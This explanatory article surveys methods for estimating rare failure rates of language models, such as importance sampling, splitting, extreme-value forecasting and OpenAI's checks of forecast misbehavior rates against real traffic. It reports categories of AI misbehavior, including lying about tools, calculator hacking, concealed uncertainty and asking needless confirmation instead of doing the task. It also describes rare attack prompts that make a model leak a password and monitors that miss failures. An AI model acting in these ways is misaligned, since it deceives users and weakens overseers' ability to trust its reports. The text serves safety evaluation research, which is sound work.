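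In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often safety-trained models give rare harmful answers. They used 313 harmful requests with no added tricks to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

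| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most probable words only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate grader could produce much of this effect by mistake. If a model never failed, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would still flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests. The actual grader was probably more accurate. If its false-alarm rate was the same for all five models, the result for Olmo-3-7B implies a rate of at most about one in 50,000 answers. Most of the answers flagged as harmful from the two Llama models and Qwen were therefore probably harmful, but estimating failure rates much below one in 10,000 would require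 an even more accurate grader.

### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied three small language models that always gave the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so only the input varied. They counted it as a "failure" when a model gave one particular token. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code.

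Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They selected target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find many of these tokens.

Both importance-sampling methods estimate how each possible change to the input would affect the target token's probability, and favor inputs that raise it. One method treats each position in the input independently. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The first worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

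Both did better than methods that don't search for failing inputs. Those methods fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. Wu and Hilton are still interested in them because importance sampling stops working when failing inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random.

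Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be turned into an importance-sampling method if the tester can compute the weights. Developers could then use red-team searches to estimate failure rates, but the weights require p(x), the probability that the exact input occurs in real use. Wu and Hilton knew p(x) because they drew every token independently from a known distribution, whereas nobody knows it for real conversations. They suggest that a separate generative model could supply these probabilities, but errors in that model would carry over into the estimated rate.

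Kim and colleagues also worked with known input probabilities, because they generated their mathematics problems from templates. They used the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal distribution in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of problems. In the first round, every name and number that can fill a blank in the template is equally likely.
2. Run the model and keep the problems it gets wrong.
3. Weight each of these by p(x) / q(x), and adjust the probability of each name or number toward its weighted share of the failures.
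4. Repeat, then use the final distribution for importance sampling.

For example, if 80 of the first 100 failures contained the fraction 2/7, later batches would contain it up to about 80% of the time.

Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than direct sampling for the same precision. The gain was largest when a few inputs caused most of the failures. They counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out occasional errors and leaves mainly inputs that fail consistently. For one model and problem, the gain grew from about 4-fold with votes over 4 answers to about 16-fold with votes over 16. The method could also distinguish between models that a benchmark would score as almost perfect. On one problem, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had estimated failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

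The procedure can't start learning until a batch contains a failure. Kim and colleagues left out model-problem combinations that had too few failures, and the rates they estimated were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, far above one in a million. They also mixed the original distribution into the proposal. If the original distribution supplies 10% of the draws, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how far one unexpected failure can distort the estimate. But the tester can still miss such failures. In the example with two scenarios, the tester usually missed the second one even though half the draws came from the rest of use.

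### Making rare outputs more common

To estimate the probability of a rare output, the tester keeps the input fixed and samples from a proposal model, a modified version of the original that fails more often. The tester then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. With access to both models, the tester can calculate these probabilities exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it generates.

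Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate harmful-answer probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Across their tests, they matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, their reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, which would contain one failure on average at a probability of one in 10,000. The comparison therefore can't show how accurate the rarest estimates are.

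Long answers make the weights unstable, because each weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% on every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token answer changes by a factor of about 17,000. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the proposal closer to the original by mixing the two models. Mixing also ensures that the proposal can produce every answer the original can.

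A proposal model can also make one form of a failure common while rarely producing another. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Suppose the original model fails in two equally common ways, and the proposal model fails the first way in half its answers but almost never the second way. The tester sees many failures but usually reports half the true rate. If the second form does appear, its weight may be so large that it determines the whole estimate.

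Yang and colleagues train a proposal model and hold it closer to the original when the weights become too uneven. They monitor this with the effective sample size, which is commonly defined as

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of sample i. For 100 samples with equal weights, it is 100. If one sample has 99 times the weight of each of the others, it is only about 4. This measure can warn of unstable weights, but only for failures in the sample. If a form of failure never appears, the effective sample size can look healthy.

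The tests used two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and covered more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In one group of tests, the model had to produce particular tokens whose probabilities were between one in ten million and one in a billion. For these events, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included.

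The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to tell whether an update has halved a failure rate.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) samples rare outputs without training a proposal model. Their method, borrowed from statistical physics, repeatedly cuts off an output and generates a new ending, favoring changes that make the output more unusual. They used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them.

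### Using a less safe version to predict a safer one

Developers often have earlier or less safe versions of a model, in which the failure is common enough to measure. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend such a version with the model being studied in different proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the model being studied. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over three equally spaced blends, they would predict 0.01% at the next step. The method assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line, which they observed in their tests but say may not hold elsewhere.

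Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and tested whether the method could tell which ones the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling to sort the requests equally well. The "30×" in their title refers to this reduction, not to how precisely the method estimates a rate. The method also did better than importance sampling, but in that comparison they used the less safe model as the proposal, without adjusting it as Angell and colleagues had.

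*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applies a similar idea to models trained to avoid a particular failure. In one example, the researchers trained a model to compare two secret codes without revealing information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand answers from either the original or the trained model would typically contain no failures, so a test of that size could not show whether the training had helped. Finding out by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand answers.

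Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change made by training, going beyond the original model if necessary, until failures are common. In one batch of 1,024 answers from a model altered this way, 124 were failures. The probabilities of the failing answers show how quickly the failure rate would fall as the model moves back toward the trained version, so one batch is enough to extrapolate. They also use the same batch for importance sampling.

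Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of values from direct sampling. The method used up to about 1,000 labeled answers and estimated failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code, which failed in only one way. For longer functions, which failed in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off because the altered model did not always reproduce every type of failure. Extrapolation avoided these large errors. Testers could run both calculations on the same answers and treat a large disagreement as a warning that the altered model may have missed some types of failure.

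The method requires full access to the probabilities of both models, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on products that return only text.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Splitting methods divide a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose a failure has three stages, each of which follows from the one before it 1% of the time. The probability of the failure is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a tester runs 10,000 trials for each stage, about 100 reach it, and the combined estimate has a relative standard error of about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 33 million trials for the same precision, compared with 30,000 here.

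Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to rare outputs in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause the model several times while it generates a set of answers and sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy some of the answers that seem more likely to fail and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

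For example, suppose a tester has 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten look likely to fail. The tester replaces those ten with 500 copies and reduces the other 990 answers to 500. The copies split the ten answers' total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. If five copies fail and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

All the text comes from the original model, so the tester needs no proposal model. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester sorts the answers, but good sorting makes it more precise. In the example, each answer that did not look promising has a weight of about 0.002, so one failure among them would make the estimate about 20 times as large. If most failures begin harmlessly, the tester will again usually get a rate that is too low and occasionally one that is far too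 high.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting for rare inputs, in the same setting as Wu and Hilton. It searches over the model's internal values instead of text, which makes it less common to find no failures and return an estimate of zero. But the method assumes a distribution for those values, and the estimate is biased if that assumption is wrong.

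They also object to how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. The loss formula is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a tester in practice would not have. The formula also penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

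When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the best earlier method based on internal values for two of the three models and nearly tied it for the third. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but overestimates would make it harder to compare two versions.

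### Extrapolating from the inputs closest to failure

An accurate estimate for one input does not give the average over all inputs. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues address both kinds of rarity by measuring elicitation probabilities for a sample of inputs and using them to forecast the highest probabilities among many more inputs.

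Their forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict things like record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the share of values above a threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. They apply it to a score that spreads out very small probabilities:

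score = −ln(−ln e)

where e is the elicitation probability. If the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, the score that one input in n exceeds lies on a straight line when plotted against ln n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it. In terms of probabilities, the line means that every tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln e by the same factor. If this factor is one half, the forecast might look like this (all numbers are invented):

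| Number of inputs | Elicitation probability that about one of them exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Evaluation |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Evaluation |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 evaluation inputs would almost certainly reveal no failures. But the elicitation probabilities suggest that 100,000 inputs would include one on which the model fails about 10% of the time.

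The highest elicitation probability is not an incident rate. To forecast overall risk, Jones and colleagues combine the measured probabilities with extrapolated ones for the rarest inputs and calculate the chance of at least one failure in n replies:

1 − Π (1 − e(xᵢ))

If this chance is 63% for 100,000 replies, the incident rate is about one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value, rising to 86% when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

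In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. But a real failure can be worded in many ways, so they also ran a smaller test in which they sampled answers to 10,000 requests and checked each answer for a keyword. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any request would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

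The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation. Forecasting from a million test inputs to a billion in use would require extrapolating by a similar factor, but measuring a million elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling would take a great deal of computation. Importance sampling can reduce the computation needed. Angell and colleagues combined their estimates for individual requests with extreme-value theory and reported accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested.

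### Failures missing from the evaluation set

Even when evaluation and deployment inputs come from the same source, as they did for Jones and colleagues, a small evaluation set may lack an entire kind of input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model for which one prompt in 100 million is likely to make it comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about 100. If scores on common prompts are unrelated to behavior on the rare ones, no forecast based on common prompts can predict these failures.

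Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that a rare kind of input present only in deployment makes the forecast too low. Sampling noise usually makes it too high, and curvature in what should be a straight line can make it too high or too low. They then tested the forecast on real prompts labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

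In one case, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050, a much smaller increase than most that Jones and colleagues tested. This may be because Jones and colleagues generated all their requests for a given substance with the same instructions, while WildChat prompts come from many people with different aims. Real traffic is more like WildChat in this respect, so forecasts of real use will probably be less accurate than those Jones and colleagues report.

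Checking that the evaluation set resembles deployment overall does not solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large enough deployment, two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures while their highest scores differ by any amount.

One proposal is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, the method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, uses the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. This could make a forecast accurate by making the model more dangerous, so the main version uses only adjustments that would lower the score of the input concerned.

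The test used a model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. For passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself fell by a factor of roughly 8. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training greatly lowered the highest probability of a leak.

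In a second test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, close to the factor of 15 from ordinary training to improve performance. On the WildChat prompts, where earlier attempts had ruined the model's replies, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

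Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password test, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model never did.

The method needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds, at least during training. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on new passwords and new layouts, but only with the kinds of attack and trap it was trained on. The method could therefore help a developer who knows about a rare kind of failure and needs repeated forecasts from small tests, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with kinds of failure that nobody has sampled.

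## Checking the forecast against what happens after release

Anyone with access to real traffic can check a forecast incident rate a few weeks after release. The check is convincing only if the developer decides beforehand how to do it, because each choice left open is a chance to make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

### What to decide before release

The grader and the period in which it counts failures both have to stay the same. Failure rates drift while a model is in use, so a developer who chose the period after the fact could pick weeks that fit the forecast. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's failures from 7 to 21 days after its release.

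The developer should also register the predictions by placing a dated copy in an archive it can't quietly edit. The registration should include the analysis plan, because a developer with 20 forecasts and several ways to score them will usually find a result that makes the method look better than it is.

Finally, the forecast should be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as assuming that the failure rate won't change. If the old model failed 50 times per 100,000 replies and the new one fails 52 times, a forecast of 55 is close, but the old rate would have been a closer estimate.

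Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4. They expected their simulation to predict failure rates more accurately than either benchmark scores or the assumption that each failure would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. They also expected no new kind of misalignment to appear above a stated rate.

### Scoring a forecast

To score the forecasts, they used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. If a forecast gives a failure rate of p and the grader then finds K failures in N replies, the loss is

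−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss is better. Suppose the grader finds 20 failures in 100,000 replies:

| Forecast per 100,000 | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 194.2 |
| 20 | 190.3 |
| 40 | 196.5 |

Only the differences in loss matter. The gap of 3.9 between the losses of the first two forecasts means that the observed count is nearly 50 times as probable at a rate of 20 as at a rate of 10. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest loss on average by giving the true rate.

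The loss depends heavily on how common a failure is. In the example, a forecast of half the true rate adds 3.9 points to the loss, but would add about 39 if there were 200 failures instead of 20. An average over categories therefore mostly reflects the common failures, even if the rare ones are more serious.

A forecast of zero causes a problem, because a single failure would then make the loss infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K failures in N replies into a rate of

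(K + ½) / (N + 1)

When there are no failures in 200,000 simulated replies, smoothing raises the forecast from zero to 0.25 failures per 100,000 replies. When there are 100 failures, it raises the forecast from 50 to 50.2, so smoothing hardly changes the forecasts for common failures.

### How accurate OpenAI's forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared forecast and real rates for 20 kinds of failure in each of three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Over these 60 pairs, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The simulation clearly distinguishes common failures from rare ones. But a method whose forecasts were always ten times too low could also have a correlation of 1. So could a method that used no information about the new model, if the same failures stayed common from one release to the next.

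On the rates published for GPT-5.4, the simulation did only slightly better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates. The correlation was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change assumption, and the median errors were factors of about 1.47 and 1.53. The simulation came within a factor of two in 15 of the 20 categories, and the no-change assumption did so in 13.

On the registered score, the simulation did slightly worse than assuming no change. It had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was higher. A few categories account for most of the difference:

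| Kind of failure | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate | Simulation's loss minus no-change loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
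| All 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

All figures are per 100,000 replies. "Confirmation hacking" means asking the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

The simulation's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled between models, and the forecast was only 4% too low. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have come out ahead overall. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 card that its judge for fabricated facts is less precise than others, so the overall result depends heavily on one of the less reliable measurements.

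Williams and colleagues used a sign-flip test to check whether the average difference could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, each category would be as likely to favor one as the other. The test therefore tries all 1,048,576 combinations of signs for the 20 differences and counts how often the average is at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed average. This happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the claim that the simulation beats the no-change assumption.

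Williams and colleagues note that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes it hard to predict them better than by assuming no change. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller proportional error than that assumption in 8. But this comparison favors the simulation, because it includes only categories where assuming no change was wrong by at least that factor. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be.

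The simulation was better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. It was right for 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content, and for 84% of large changes when misalignment is included. Nine of the 13 came from earlier releases that OpenAI analyzed in hindsight, but the simulation was also right for all four from GPT-5.4. For smaller changes in disallowed content, it was right in 8 of 14 cases, which is close to chance. The score over all 27 changes, 74%, is therefore a better guide than the score for large changes to how much a developer should trust a predicted rise or fall.

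A forecast can also get the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong. The simulation predicted that extremist content would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 4.6. For calculator hacking, assuming no change was much more accurate than the simulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. Only another release can show whether their later software change fixed the problem.

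### What the corrections did to the claims

OpenAI preregistered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4 and scored the second. It registered the first on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered the second on April 20, after the two-week measurement period had ended. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21, so the results could not have influenced the second set.

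After looking at the results, the team found the mistake in the benchmark fit and a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the registration gave as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Version | Categories won against no change | p | Categories won against benchmark scores | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
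| Final, with mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The copying error alone explains why the simulation's average loss looked lower than the no-change assumption's in April and higher in the final version. The wrong figure made fabricated facts appear to have more than quadrupled, and the simulation scored better because it had predicted part of that rise, most of which came from the error.

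The corrections came too late for the final p-value of 0.047 to count as confirmation. The March forecasts were the only ones registered before release, and they did not significantly beat either baseline. The evidence for the simulation is therefore mostly how well it predicted large changes, which the registered tests did not test separately.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this history, since readers would otherwise have seen only the final numbers. A developer could catch such mistakes earlier by registering the scoring code with the forecasts and running it on a past release first.

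### Bounding failures that nobody forecast

A forecast covers only the kinds of failure on the developer's list. To address unlisted kinds, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would occur at or above a detectable rate of 2.86 per 100,000 replies.

That threshold follows from three assumptions. The audit finds every new kind of failure that appears at least 10 times in the sample, there are at most 10 new kinds, and the chance of missing any of them should be at most 5%. Each kind can then have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. To meet that condition, a kind of failure has to occur about 20 times on average, and 20 in 700,000 replies is 2.86 per 100,000.

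The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new kinds of failure. But the threshold depends on how many examples the audit is assumed to need to notice a pattern. If it needed 50, the threshold would rise to about 10 per 100,000. Even at the published threshold, a service that writes 100 million replies a day could produce nearly 2,900 failures a day of a kind that the audit was not designed to catch.

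### Forecasts that OpenAI has not scored

OpenAI first published pre-release rate estimates in its GPT-5.4 system card, as a pilot, and did so again for GPT-5.5. When the GPT-5.6 card came out in July 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its simulation too much since then. It promised to make such checks a priority. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6* that changes in method make many of the card's measurements incompatible with those in earlier cards.

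The alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card, published eight weeks later, does not compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with real rates either. It presents a new simulation of internal coding work. The closest result to such a check is that GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehavior rose by a similar amount in the simulation and in real internal use.

A developer can improve the simulation and still check its forecasts. It can keep the old grader and run it on a sample of the new model's traffic, while using the new grader for the next forecast. Without running the old grader, the developer could improve the method with every release but never build up a track record for it.

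### Automated driving as a comparison

Developers of automated cars have faced the same problem for longer, and their failures are easier to count. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety without any model of traffic. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as those drivers. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

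Researchers have tried to shorten this with models of natural traffic. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Ding Zhao and colleagues, 2017) used recorded driving in Michigan to model how people cut in front of other cars, then used importance sampling to concentrate on dangerous cut-ins. A thousand simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving. The paper estimated a crash rate for a simulated automated car but had no real crashes to compare it with.

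In *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) checked the traffic model itself by simulating human drivers at a roundabout in Ann Arbor. The simulated crash rates and crash types were similar to the real ones. This is a stronger test than aviation's encounter models usually get, because it compares the accidents as well as the movements that lead up to them. But it covers only human drivers at a few locations and does not show that a simulation can predict how often an automated car will crash.

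Real crash counts for automated cars now exist. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Deaths are still too rare for such a comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about a 25% chance of covering 127 million miles without a death.

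These studies test whether the cars are safer than human drivers, not whether anyone predicted their crash rate. To test a prediction, Waymo could publish an expected crash rate for each new city before starting service there, then compare it with the crashes counted over a fixed number of miles. OpenAI has gone further in testing its forecasts, although those forecasts are of a grader's output, while Waymo counts physical harm.

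### Why tests cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

For the most dangerous failures, even a large and well-planned check may not observe any. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that should fail at most once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take more than 11 years to accumulate that many hours, and any change to the software would raise the question of whether the earlier hours still counted.

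They also rejected the popular shortcut of running several independently written programs and letting them outvote a faulty one. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies to an AI model with a monitor. Suppose the model fails once in 100,000 replies and the monitor misses 1% of failures on average. The monitor might miss far more than 1% of the most serious kind of failure, so we can't simply multiply the two rates and claim one undetected failure in ten million replies.

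Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and we had no particular expectation about its failure rate beforehand. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 99% chance of running another 10 hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. A clean record therefore supports confidence only for a period much shorter than the record. Anyone who is confident after a few thousand hours of testing that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must have been nearly that confident before the testing.

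Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others later applied to automated cars, accepts this point and asks how much prior confidence would help. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in ten million", and the method then assumes the least favorable distribution of rates consistent with it. Suppose the goal is 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million:

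| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in ten million | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |

The rule of three, which uses no prior belief, requires about 3 million. Strong prior confidence can therefore cut the testing by almost three-quarters, while weak confidence gives no advantage under such cautious assumptions. The 90% prior confidence has to come from something other than the tests, such as a mathematical proof about the software or a long record with similar systems. Developers of language models have little such evidence, because nobody can yet derive a failure rate from a model's design, and a new model may behave differently from the last.

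One advantage AI services have over aircraft is that they accumulate use faster. A service with 100 million conversations a day reaches three billion in a month. If none of them contained the failure, that would support an upper bound of one in a billion on the failure rate. But the evidence arrives only after the public has taken the risk, and the developer may replace the model within weeks. The grader would also have to be almost perfect, because even one false alarm per 10,000 harmless conversations would give people 300,000 false alarms to check.

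### Incident reports and outside audits

Reports of serious incidents can reveal failures that sampling and grading both missed. The reports alone are rarely enough to estimate a failure rate, because many incidents go unreported and the reports don't show how much the system was used.

Incomplete reports can still show that a forecast was too low. Suppose a developer predicts one serious failure per 100 million conversations, and the first 300 million conversations lead to 12 confirmed reports. If the forecast were right, we would expect about three failures, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 1 in 14,000. Any unreported failures would put the forecast even further off. But a lack of reports wouldn't show that the forecast was right, since failures could have gone unnoticed.

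Comparing two separate sources of reports can also indicate how many failures both missed. If a monitor finds 60 failures, users report 30, and 20 appear on both lists, then the monitor caught two-thirds of the failures that users reported. If it caught the same share of all failures, there were 90 in total, and 20 of them appear on neither list. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The method underestimates the total if obvious failures are more likely to appear on both lists, which is probable here.

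California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, so these reports will include little about everyday failures such as fabricated facts. Companies can also report voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. We can't treat these as a rate of one a month, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish. They are more useful for checking whether the forecast left out any kinds of failure.

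Outside auditors could supply what incident reports lack. With access to usage records, they could confirm how many conversations or agent tasks a rate is based on and draw their own random sample for people to grade. They could also hold the registered forecasts and the frozen grader, and run the comparison themselves. Outsiders now have only OpenAI's word that nobody on the team saw the real rates before April 21. An auditor who controlled access to those rates could confirm such a claim, and could insist on scoring the old forecasts when a developer changes its method.

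## When past use does not represent future use

A forecasting method that works for one release can fail for the next because use has changed. Air traffic changes over years, but the use of an AI system can change within days when a developer adds a tool or someone publishes an exploit.

### Drift

Failure rates change even without a new model release. In OpenAI's data, the rate for the median category varied more within one release than between adjacent releases. Above the 75th percentile, however, Williams and colleagues found more variation between adjacent releases than within one, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

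World events, school terms and new third-party tools can change what people ask for. Privacy updates can change which conversations a developer may sample, so the measured rate can change even if use stays the same.

Drift shows up as weekly failure counts that vary more than chance would explain. If the true rate is steady at 20 failures per 100,000 replies and a grader labels 100,000 replies a week, about 95% of weekly counts should fall between 11 and 29. To find out whether the users or the product changed, a developer can run the same model with the same instructions on conversations from different weeks. Any difference in failure rate beyond chance then comes from the conversations.

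A forecast should also carry a wider margin for drift. Suppose that sampling error alone puts a forecast within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate 95% of the time, and that past rates drifted by less than a factor of 2.2 in 95% of comparable periods (both numbers are invented). If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined margin is

exp √((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2.2)²) ≈ 2.4

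Sampling ten times as many conversations would reduce this only to about 2.2. Using newer conversations could help more, because it leaves less time for drift.

### New abilities and longer tasks

A margin based on past drift covers only changes about as large as those seen before. A new ability can create situations that no log contains, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to such a step change.

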